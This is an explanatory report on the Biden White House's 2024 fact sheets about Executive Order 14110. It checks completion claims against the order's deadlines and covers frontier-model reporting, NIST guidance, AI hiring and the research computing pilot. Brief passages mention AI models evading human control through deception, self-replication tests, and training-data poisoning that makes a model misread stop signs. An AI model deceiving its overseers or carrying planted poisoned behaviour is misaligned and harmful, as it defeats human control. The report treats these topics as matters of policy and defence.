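# The Biden White House fact sheets on Executive Order 14110 deadlines, 2024

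## The order's deadlines and the five fact sheets

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set out a US government policy for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and trustworthy. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, most with a deadline counted in days. The White House then issued five fact sheets summarizing the government's work, on January 29, March 28, April 29, July 26 and October 30, 2024. Each time, it announced that agencies had finished every action due by then. To judge those announcements, a reader has to look at particular tasks, but first needs to know which tasks had deadlines and who decided that a task was finished.

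### What the order asked for

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch departments and agencies, issued without a vote in Congress. It binds the government as long as it rests on powers that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, but it cannot appropriate money, and a later president can cancel it with another order. Biden cited both sources of authority at the start of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and qualified some of the tasks with phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations".

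The order is 36 pages long. Biden began with eight principles, covering safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. He then assigned tasks of widely varying size to named officials. The Secretary of the Treasury had to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The Secretary of Energy had to open an office to coordinate AI work across the department's programs and its 17 national laboratories. The Secretary of Commerce had to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government on their training plans and safety tests. The State Department, by contrast, only had to "consider" updating a 2009 list of skills that helps determine which exchange visitors must spend two years in their home country after their stay.

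The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies. The National Law Review lists the Federal Reserve, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission among them. Biden encouraged these agencies to act but did not direct them to.

Deadlines ran from the day of signing. The earliest was day 45 (December 14, 2023), followed by day 90 (January 28, 2024), day 120 (February 27), day 150 (March 28), day 180 (April 27), day 240 (June 26), day 270 (July 26) and day 365 (October 29). Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calculated these dates in a public line-by-line tracker of the order. Some deadlines depended on when earlier tasks were finished. Once the Department of Homeland Security had completed its AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, transport and finance, White House officials had 240 days to take steps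 toward making parts of them mandatory. Stanford put that deadline at December 22, 2024. The last fixed deadline was day 540 (April 22, 2025), for the National Science Foundation to establish four new AI research institutes.

### How many tasks had dates

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), published 17 days after the signing, broke the order into 150 requirements, each a distinct task for an agency or official. More than 50 federal entities had the main responsibility for at least one. The offices around the president had 25, the Department of Commerce had 24, and 13 applied to all agencies or a broad group of them. Other sources gave less precise counts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, put the number at "over 100" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Axios (2024) wrote of "hundreds of deadlines". Stanford published its list of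 requirements, so readers can check its count.

The Stanford researchers also sorted the requirements by type. A time-boxed requirement has a deadline. An open-ended requirement is a definite task with no deadline, such as the instruction to Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. An ongoing requirement calls for continuous or repeated work, such as the Attorney General's duty to coordinate the enforcement of civil rights law where AI is involved. Time-boxed requirements made up 72 percent of the total, and 42 requirements had no deadline.

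The White House's final count of completed actions evidently covered the requirements that had dates. Of the order's 150 requirements, 42 had no date, which leaves 108. Stanford found that 94 percent of the dates fell within a year of the signing, so 101 or 102 requirements were due by October 29, 2024. The next day, the White House put the number of completed actions at "more than one hundred in all", counting only actions that the order had set "for this past year".

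The October claim leaves out 48 or 49 requirements, about a third of the order. Of these, 42 had no deadline and six or seven were due after the first year. Agencies worked on some of them. Homeland Security launched its board in April 2024, and by October the National Science Foundation had established two of the four research institutes. But the White House never announced that agencies had finished all the undated tasks, and for many it is hard to say what would count as finishing. For instance, Biden told the Small Business Administration to "prioritize" certain funds for AI-related work. In its research on earlier AI orders, Stanford HAI had found that agencies verifiably carried out requirements with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without. So the October claim covers the two-thirds of the order where a high completion rate was most likely.

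The two totals agree less closely than they appear to, because the White House counted "actions" that do not match Stanford's requirements one to one. The order told Homeland Security to create a single program against AI-related theft of intellectual property. In April, according to the Stanford HAI tracker, the White House listed that program as three accomplishments: a training course, more information sharing and dedicated staff. It also merged tasks, covering what Stanford treated as two requirements with a single line in March about the State Department's skills list. Because splitting tasks raises the White House total and merging them lowers it, the match at roughly a hundred is good evidence of the scope of the claim but poor evidence about any one task.

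### How the White House put a fact sheet together

At a hearing in December 2023, before the first big deadline, Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on government technology, said she was skeptical that agencies would keep to the timetable "because their track record is pretty useless", the federal technology news site MeriTalk reported. Day 90 fell on a Sunday the following month. On the Monday, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, convened the White House AI Council, a body of senior officials from across the departments, and the White House published the January sheet with the agencies' reports of completion.

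For all five sheets, agencies told the White House what they had done, and the White House published a summary under a few headings, followed by a table of individual actions. In the first four, the White House wrote that agencies had "reported" completion, but in October it announced completion in the administration's own name. None of the five sheets mentions a check by anyone outside the agencies concerned. Axios noted on the day of the January sheet that not much was known about the substance of what agencies were producing.

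The tables are the closest thing to a full accounting, and they are hard to find now. The text of the archived White House pages ends just after the sentence that introduces the table, as does the copy of the January sheet at the American Presidency Project, an academic archive of presidential documents. The tables certainly existed, because the law firm Akin Gump linked to the April one in *White House Announces Key AI Actions After AI Executive Order* (2024), and MeriTalk described the January one. According to MeriTalk, the January table had 29 actions, of which agencies had completed three ahead of schedule and seven had no specific deadline. The remaining 19 were presumably those due by day 90, which agrees with Stanford's count that nearly a fifth of the 108 dated requirements fell due by then.

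Many rows from the first three tables survive as quotations in the Stanford HAI tracker. Its researchers last updated their status entries on June 18, 2024, before the July and October tables came out. Even a complete set of tables might not list every completed activity, because the White House introduced each table as a summary of "many of the activities" that agencies had completed.

### The five claims

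The completion claims below are in the White House's own words.

| Fact sheet (2024) | Deadline covered | Completion claim | Main new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Day 90, January 28 | "completed all of the 90-day actions tasked by the E.O." | Reporting duties for AI developers; proposed rule on foreign customers of US cloud companies; AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure; pilot of a national research computing resource |
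| March 28 | Day 150, March 28 | "completed all of the 150-day actions tasked by the E.O" | Government-wide policy on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) |
| April 29 | Day 180, April 27 | "completed all of the 180-day actions in the E.O. on schedule" | Screening framework for makers of synthetic DNA and RNA; draft technical guidance on AI risks; guidance on AI in hiring, housing and public benefits |
| July 26 | Day 270, July 26 | "completed all of the 270-day actions in the Executive Order on schedule" | Apple's voluntary commitments; final guidance on generative AI; draft guidelines on misuse of powerful models; plan for global AI standards |
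| October 30 | Day 365, October 29 | "completed on schedule each action that the Executive Order tasked for this past year" | National Security Memorandum on AI; policy on buying AI (M-24-18); testing agreements with two AI developers |

The White House's claims grew stronger over the year. In January and March it said only that the work was complete. In April it added "on schedule" and said agencies had also met every 90-, 120- and 150-day deadline. In July it said they had completed every task required so far on time.

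Strictly speaking, two of the tasks that the White House called "on schedule" were slightly late. The Department of Labor had until December 14, 2023 to publish a request for public input on occupations short of US workers. According to the Stanford HAI tracker, it posted the request on its website on December 15, and the Federal Register carried it on December 21. The White House science office had until Saturday, April 27, 2024, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce timeline, to release its framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and it did so the following Monday. Delays of a few days matter little for policy, but they show that the White House was using "on schedule" in an everyday sense and not holding each task to the exact date.

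A deadline could also pass with nothing for the public to see, since many tasks ended in a document for the president. The July sheet listed as complete a Commerce report on powerful AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, and described it as prepared and soon to be released. The order required Commerce to submit the report to the president by day 270 but set no date for publication, so Commerce could meet its deadline before the report was public. Similarly, two White House officials had until July 26 to submit a proposed National Security Memorandum to Biden, who issued the memorandum in October. In July, outside readers could not check for themselves whether either document had been submitted.

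The March sheet's main item, by contrast, was fully public. Vice President Kamala Harris used the sheet to announce that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, was issuing memorandum M-24-10, the first government-wide policy on the risks of federal AI use. The memorandum came out exactly 150 days after the order. It also filled an older gap, since GAO had reported in December 2023 that OMB had not yet written the guidance on agencies' acquisition and use of AI that earlier requirements called for.

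As the White House summarized it, M-24-10 required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to work against algorithmic discrimination. An agency that could not apply the safeguards had to stop using the system, unless its leaders could justify keeping it because stopping would increase overall risks to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. In one of the White House's examples, airline passengers could still refuse facial recognition at airport security without losing their place in line. Each agency also had to name a Chief AI Officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, including those that affect rights or safety. The larger agencies had until May 27, 2024 to set up governance boards under a deputy secretary or someone of similar rank.

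The order required OMB to issue the policy, and OMB did. But agencies had until December 1, 2024, a month after the last fact sheet, to put the safeguards in place. When the White House announced in October that a year's worth of actions was complete, the protections that M-24-10 promised to travelers and patients were not yet due. Under much of the order, an agency completes its task by producing a document, which others then carry out on a later timetable.

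Some of the White House's announcements were unrelated to the deadlines. The headline of the July sheet gave equal prominence to Apple, which had signed the voluntary AI commitments that 15 other US companies had made to Biden and Harris in 2023. Those commitments predated the order, and Apple's signature fulfilled none of its requirements. The same sheet lists a United Nations resolution on AI and a declaration on military AI endorsed by 55 countries among the government's achievements. The order called for American leadership abroad, but as a continuing effort with few set dates. The length of a sheet is therefore a poor measure of how many deadlines agencies had met.

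President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 that April, according to GAO.

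## Reporting of large AI models and computing clusters

Most of the order's tasks applied only to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies. Biden gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo until day 90 (January 28, 2024) to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on them to the government. The White House listed this first among the achievements in its January fact sheet. The claim is hard for outsiders to check because the law keeps companies' answers confidential.

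### Who had to report, and what

Companies had to report to the government if they were developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards against misuse.

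These companies had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about any training under way or planned and how they protected it from physical and cyber threats. They also had to report who owned and held a model's weights and how they kept the weights secure. They had to share the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and describe what they had done in response. Until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, due on day 270, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

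The duty to report computing clusters was broader. It applied to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, whether or not they trained models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

### The interim thresholds

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the Commerce Department needed a test that companies could apply in advance. Biden told the department to set the technical conditions for reporting models and clusters, and to update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also applied to any computing cluster that was housed in a single datacenter, had network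 links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Some copies of the order print the reporting thresholds without superscripts. The Stanford HAI tracker, for example, shows 10²⁶, 10²³ and 10²⁰ as "1026", "1023" and "1020".

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold could train a reportable general model in about a month. Running at its theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, it would reach the general-model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because processors spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

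The cluster threshold was much less useful for finding developers of biological models. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold performs 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes. A cluster a hundred times smaller, which nobody would have to report, takes about three days.

### A demand and a proposal

The January fact sheet included two reporting measures with very different legal force. The White House wrote that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information". The other measure was only a draft rule that would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

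Biden directed the Commerce Department to "propose regulations" on cloud companies within 90 days and set no date for making them final. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, published the draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on Monday, January 29, the day after the Sunday deadline. Stanford HAI rated the task "implemented". It gave the same rating to a related task not due until April, because the draft covered that too. That task was to propose that cloud companies make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

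The draft imposed no immediate obligations on companies and only invited comments until April 29, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. The Friday before, Raimondo had likewise said, "We're beginning the process of requiring" such reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

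Part of the draft originated well before the order. On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21. The January 2024 draft combined that unfinished work with the new reporting requirements for AI training.

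For AI developers, by contrast, Biden wrote that Commerce "shall require" reports by day 90. A proposal would not have been enough.

### Whether companies actually reported

The first public evidence came on Friday, January 26, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that her department was using the Defense Production Act to run a mandatory survey. Companies would have to report each new large language model they trained and share their safety data. Techstrong's *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* noted that she gave no start date. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) interpreted her remarks to mean that the administration was still "preparing" to use the Act. On January 29, the White House wrote that agencies had used it.

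Commerce reported in a September proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that it had issued a mandatory survey on January 26, two days before the deadline. The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a survey could create a binding duty without a new rule. The January claim is therefore correct, at least in that Commerce had demanded reports by day 90.

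Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), published that February, found enough evidence in public statements and press reports to rate the reporting requirements "in progress" but no higher. Commerce had not revealed its dealings with companies, or even which companies had to comply. The researchers also expected that full implementation would require continued collection and evaluation of companies' information, despite resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. They had less evidence on computing clusters, which Raimondo had not mentioned. They kept the "in progress" ratings in their last update in June, before the September proposal gave a date for the survey.

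The September proposal supports their caution on two points. Commerce wrote that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use models. By that description, the survey would have missed an organization that owned a huge cluster but built no models, although Biden had asked for reports from every owner of such a cluster. Commerce also wrote that the new rule would require companies that had answered the survey to report any changes since then. That requirement would hardly have been necessary if the survey had already set up the continuous reporting the order called for.

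In October the White House went further than it had in January, writing that companies "have notified" the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their training plans and the large clusters they possessed. This was a direct official statement that Commerce had received information, but it gave no names or numbers and did not mention the security of model weights. Commerce published the same sentences in its own October statement, which therefore adds no independent confirmation. Commerce could not easily have offered proof, because the Act forbids it to disclose survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

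### The quarterly reporting rule

The September proposal would have replaced the one-time survey with quarterly reporting. Each quarter, any US person or organization that had crossed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would have to notify Commerce by email. The department would then send questions about training, weights and safety tests, to be answered within 30 days. Anyone who had filed a notification but had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before they could stop filing.

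Commerce kept the order's main threshold for models but changed much of the rest.

| | Order's interim threshold | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed, in operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 |
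| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No such condition |

Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, would count as two operations. Counting it as one would halve the measured size of a training run. Companies would also have to state a cluster's speed without "sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and lets chipmakers advertise higher speeds.

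Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The zero is puzzling because the department had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier and would report in October that they had told it about their large clusters. Confidentiality may explain the wide range. Commerce put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. It also noted that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was therefore aimed mostly at models that companies had yet to build.

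### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics objected more to the legal basis for the reports than to the reports themselves. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had intended the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in wartime. She replied with other examples of its use, such as semiconductors, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the reporting, objected that these examples did not justify using the Act for AI.

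Ashley Mehra made the fuller legal case in a January 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Mehra argued that the Act defines "national defense" narrowly and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible production and supply crises. On this view, Biden lacked statutory authority for parts of the order and had set a precedent for regulating AI through a law written for another purpose.

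Commerce had given its answer in the September proposal. The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense, and it defines national defense to include homeland security. Commerce argued that the government needs to know whether the best AI models will be available, reliable and secure against attack, because makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. Commerce asked about biological weapons and self-replication because, it said, the government also needs to know what adversaries could do with the models.

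The two sides were partly arguing about different powers. Mehra's history of production crises weighs most against using the Act to direct what companies make. Collecting information is a separate power, and Commerce regularly uses it to survey industries about their supply chains, finances and research. That makes the January survey fairly defensible. The quarterly rule was harder to defend, because an open-ended duty to disclose safety tests looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. Commerce replied that a fast-changing technology requires an "ongoing assessment".

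### After the revocation

Neither proposal appears to have become a binding rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, listed the quarterly rule as unfinished that November. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed Biden's instructions but left the Defense Production Act and Trump's own 2021 order on cloud customers in place. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still had the quarterly rule at the final-rule stage, but did not include the cloud draft in its list of highlights. By 2026, neither rule appeared as pending, completed or withdrawn in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, the law firm Sandler,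 Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a later agenda. Both lists are selective, so they do not show whether Commerce formally dropped either rule.

As of late 2026, the main federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, Commerce used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had already compared the administration's moves that spring to Biden's policy, which it described as having companies submit models for government review before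 release. The comparison is loose, since section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report information about their models but not to hand the models over. Outsiders again have little information. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework.

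## NIST guidance, federal AI hiring and the research computing pilot

Companies' reports to the Commerce Department were confidential, so outsiders had little more than officials' word that they existed. Three other groups of tasks left far more public evidence: technical guidance for AI developers, a drive to hire AI specialists into government, and a pilot program giving researchers computing power. For these, anyone can compare the order's wording with what agencies produced. The two match closely for the computing pilot and less closely for part of the guidance. For hiring, the White House's most prominent numbers measured something the order had not required.

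### NIST's guidance for developers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, had until day 270 (July 26, 2024) to establish two sets of guidelines. The first covered the development and use of AI in general. As part of this set, the order's text in the Federal Register required NIST to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling AI risks, to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST also had to extend its Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI and dual-use foundation models, and to launch an initiative to create benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The second set was to enable developers to red-team their models.

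NIST released drafts of the two companion documents on April 29, along with two other drafts. In *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*, NIST promised final versions later in the year. The White House accurately described them that day as drafts released for public comment. The final versions came out on July 26, the day of the deadline.

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers can take against them, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The risks include easier cyberattacks, disinformation, hate speech and "confabulation", where a model makes things up. Organizations choose the actions that fit their goals and priorities.

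The second document (NIST SP 800-218A) addresses a weakness that ordinary advice on secure coding doesn't cover. An attacker can compromise a generative model through its training data without touching its code. NIST gives the example of planted data that teaches a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The document recommends, among other things, that developers check training data for poisoning, bias, tampering and too little variety.

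On the third item, Biden had asked NIST only to launch an initiative, so NIST could comply without producing any benchmarks. In April it started a series of challenges to develop ways of telling AI-generated content from human work. Stanford HAI took this as a sign that the item was in progress. The challenges match the item only loosely, since detecting AI-generated text is quite different from measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

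The status of the red-teaming guidelines is less clear. On July 26 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST to support the order, published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It proposed seven voluntary approaches to keeping people from using a model to develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or generate child sexual abuse material. The White House put this draft first in its July list of actions that agencies had "reported today as complete", though it was open for comment until September 9.

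The White House accurately wrote in the July entry that NIST had "released for public comment" new guidelines. But Biden had told NIST to "establish appropriate guidelines", including procedures and processes, so that developers could conduct red-teaming tests. Whether a draft meets that instruction depends on how strictly one reads it.

On a strict reading, NIST missed the deadline. The order required it to establish guidelines, which means settling them, and NIST was still asking the public what to change. Biden used the word "propose" in the order when he wanted only a proposal, as with the rule for cloud companies. NIST also finished its two companion documents by the same date.

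The order can reasonably be read more loosely. It requires the work to include "coordinating or developing" guidelines on the safety of dual-use models, and an agency that publishes a full draft is developing them. The guidelines were voluntary, so a developer could follow the July text as easily as a final one. In response to the same section's call for testing environments, NIST also released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much various attacks degrade a model's performance.

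The strict reading is more convincing because the looser one accounts for the supporting tasks but not for the main instruction. NIST's later conduct also suggests that the work was unfinished. In January 2025 it asked for comments on a second draft, and the notice, listed in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), ties that draft to the order's red-teaming paragraph. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new version added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk and two more, one on chemical and biological risks and one on cybersecurity. Developers therefore got some of the material most useful for designing tests almost six months after the deadline.

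The delay also mattered for the companies' duty to report safety tests, because the order tied the content of those reports to NIST's red-teaming guidance once it existed. In October the White House wrote that the institute and NIST had "published frameworks" for managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use models, but it no longer mentioned that the institute's document was a draft.

Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out. The comment period ran until March 15, 2025, but no final version appears to have followed. The institute has changed its name and emphasis. By March 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and slides from NIST (2026) list its focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries. Its web page now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing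 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page still lists developing guidelines and best practices among the center's duties, now for measuring and improving the security of "SI systems".

### The report on open-weight models

The White House's July fact sheet also listed the Commerce report on models with publicly available weights as complete before its release, so this item looked unfinished too. The claim of completion holds up much better for this report than for the first item.

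Commerce had to consult the public and then submit the report to the president, but it did not have to publish it. Biden said so when he wanted a public document. For example, he told the Treasury to "issue a public report" on AI and banks' cybersecurity, so the difference in wording was probably deliberate.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency responsible for the report, had opened the consultation in February and received hundreds of comments. On July 26 the Department of Commerce announced that NTIA had delivered the report, and NTIA (2024) published it on July 30. Commerce is the only source for the delivery date, but an agency is unlikely to have written and cleared such a report over the weekend between the two dates. Stanford's researchers rated neither task because they stopped updating their ratings in June.

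### Hiring AI specialists

Section 10.2 of the order began what the administration called the AI Talent Surge, and most of its deadlines concerned the hiring process. White House officials had to choose priority areas and convene a task force by day 45. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had to review by day 60 whether agencies needed direct-hire authority, which lets them skip parts of the usual competitive process. OPM also had to coordinate a shared recruitment round by day 90, issue guidance on pay by day 120 and set a policy on skills-based hiring by day 180.

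The order told agencies to hire AI talent "rapidly" and to use every appropriate authority to do so, but it didn't say how many people to hire or by when. Agencies could therefore have met every deadline for these hiring tasks while recruiting very few people. The only similar figure, 500 researchers by 2025, is for a Department of Energy program to train scientists.

In March, the White House announced a commitment to hire 100 AI professionals by summer 2024, and its three later fact sheets gave running totals.

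| Fact sheet (2024) | Figure | Whom the White House counted |
|---|---|---|
| March 28 | 100 by summer (commitment) | "AI professionals" |
| April 29 | Over 150 hired | "AI and AI-enabling professionals" |
| July 26 | Over 200 hired | "hires" made through the surge |
| October 30 | Over 250 hired | "AI practitioners" |

In April the White House reported 150 hires, exceeding the target of 100 it had announced a month earlier, but it counted them from the signing of the order. At an even pace over those six months, agencies would have passed 100 around the end of February, before the White House announced the target. Either the target was easy to meet or the April total covered more kinds of job.

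The second explanation is plausible, because the label had come to cover more kinds of jobs. The White House did not define "AI-enabling" in the fact sheets. The order treats technology governance and privacy as related talent needs, and the White House said the hires' work included advising on AI investments and writing policy on the government's use of AI. Agencies may need people who do this work, but a reader who sees "AI practitioners" in October is likely to think of engineers. The steady rise from 150 to 250 suggests that the White House was adding to one running total and changing its name. Without a breakdown by job, nobody can tell how many of the 250 would have counted toward the original 100.

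As part of the surge, the Department of Homeland Security planned to hire 50 specialists for its new AI Corps, and by October it had hired over 30. The White House had given no date for reaching 50, so the department had not missed a deadline.

The formal tasks are easier to check than the totals. Stanford HAI found by February 2024 that OPM had authorized direct hiring of AI specialists across the government and opened a shared recruitment round for data scientists. The task force's progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, is public, although Biden had asked only that it be sent to him. The White House reported that by October OPM had also helped run three career fairs, which drew more than 3,000 job seekers.

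Few of the people hired seem to have stayed. Brian Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (TIME, April 2025) cited several former officials who said the new administration had quickly forced out most of the hires. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 AI experts in under a year, estimated that about 10 percent, or some 25 people, were still in government. She had resigned 23 days into Trump's term, and her estimate is not an official count. The White House did not respond to TIME's questions.

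A heavy loss is plausible, given what is known about the cuts. The Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed-term contracts. It also absorbed the U.S. Digital Service, which had helped recruit for the surge. Anyone hired in 2024 was more vulnerable to dismissal than a long-serving colleague. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) confirms that many agencies had been reducing their probationary staff since January 2025, in response to presidential directives and OPM guidance.

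The losses went well beyond the surge. Agencies lost around 20,000 technology workers in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Only about 450 of them were laid off. Many of the others retired, resigned or accepted a deferred resignation offer, which came with a warning that the government could not guarantee their jobs. The small number of layoffs is hard to reconcile with the account of a purge, but it may leave out people fired during probation, and resignations after such a warning are not entirely voluntary.

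On April 3, 2025, when many of Biden's recruits were already gone, Trump's budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience building and deploying AI systems. Nextgov reported that the administration was hiring technology workers again by February 2026.

### The research computing pilot

Training and testing large AI models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan to share computing power, data, models and training materials with researchers across the country. Biden gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) until day 90, January 28, 2024, to launch a pilot. Other agencies had until day 45 to tell NSF what they could contribute.

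NSF launched the pilot on January 24, four days early. Stanford HAI counted 10 federal agencies and 25 outside organizations as NSF's partners, while the White House counted 11 and more than 25. The federal figures agree if the White House included NSF itself. There is less public evidence of the agencies' reports to NSF. An NSF spokesperson told the news site FedScoop in early January that partners had submitted proposals, and NSF later listed each partner's contribution on its website. Stanford HAI accepted this as proof that the agencies had met their obligation.

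After the pilot launched, NSF and the Department of Energy invited requests for computing time. They announced the first 35 projects on May 6, more than three months after the launch. Of these, 27 received time on systems funded by NSF and eight on Energy Department systems. In July the White House reported awards to over 80 research teams, and in October it reported awards to over 150 teams in 34 states. The teams' subjects included deepfake detection, AI safety, medical diagnosis and materials engineering.

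As with hiring, these totals go beyond what the order required. Biden had asked for a pilot that would "pursue" the necessary infrastructure and make a first attempt at combining resources from different places. He set no minimum number of users or amount of computing time. The order could not provide a budget, so the pilot relied on contributions from agencies, companies and nonprofits. This helps explain how NSF could open it within three months, but it also left the larger resource dependent on later funding decisions.

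In February 2024, Stanford HAI rated the pilot's launch "implemented" and the hiring surge only "in progress", though the White House had presented both as successes. The two tasks required different evidence of completion. The launch took place on a particular day, and the researchers could confirm it without relying on the fact sheet because NSF had opened a website, partners inside and outside government had made their own announcements, and reporters had covered the event.

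Stanford's researchers rated the hiring surge "in progress" because its "full scale" was unknown. They could confirm that OPM had granted new powers and begun recruiting, but they could not find out how many people agencies had hired. The order set no target number of hires, and no single event would mark the surge as complete. The White House published its first total two months later, but even that would not have settled the matter, because it came without a list of jobs or agencies that outsiders could check.

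## How outside trackers judged completion

Stanford HAI looked for public evidence on every line of the order. It confirmed roughly half of the tasks that the White House had announced as complete by January 2024 and under three-quarters of those announced by April. GAO, which had access to agencies' internal documents, confirmed every task it examined. The two results are compatible because the teams examined different tasks and accepted different evidence. Neither team required an agency to have met its deadline, so their findings don't show whether tasks were completed "on schedule."

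### Stanford's ratings

The Stanford HAI tracker gives each requirement a row with three status columns, which show what the White House said, what the responsible agency said, and what outsiders could verify. Stanford HAI explained in February 2024 that the researchers rated a requirement "implemented" if they found enough public evidence, apart from the fact sheets, that it had been fully implemented, such as an official announcement or independent reporting. They rated it "in progress" if the agency had finished only part of it, if the extent of the work was unclear, or if the task called for continuing action. If they found no conclusive evidence, they rated it "not verifiably implemented".

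The researchers matched the 29 actions in the White House's January claim to 31 requirements, 21 of which were due by day 90. They rated 11 of the 21 as implemented, eight as in progress and two as not verifiably implemented. These ratings give three different completion rates, depending on the standard for completion.

| Standard | Requirements that meet it | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The White House announced completion | 21 | 100 percent |
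| Public evidence shows full implementation or progress | 19 | 90 percent |
| Public evidence shows full implementation | 11 | 52 percent |

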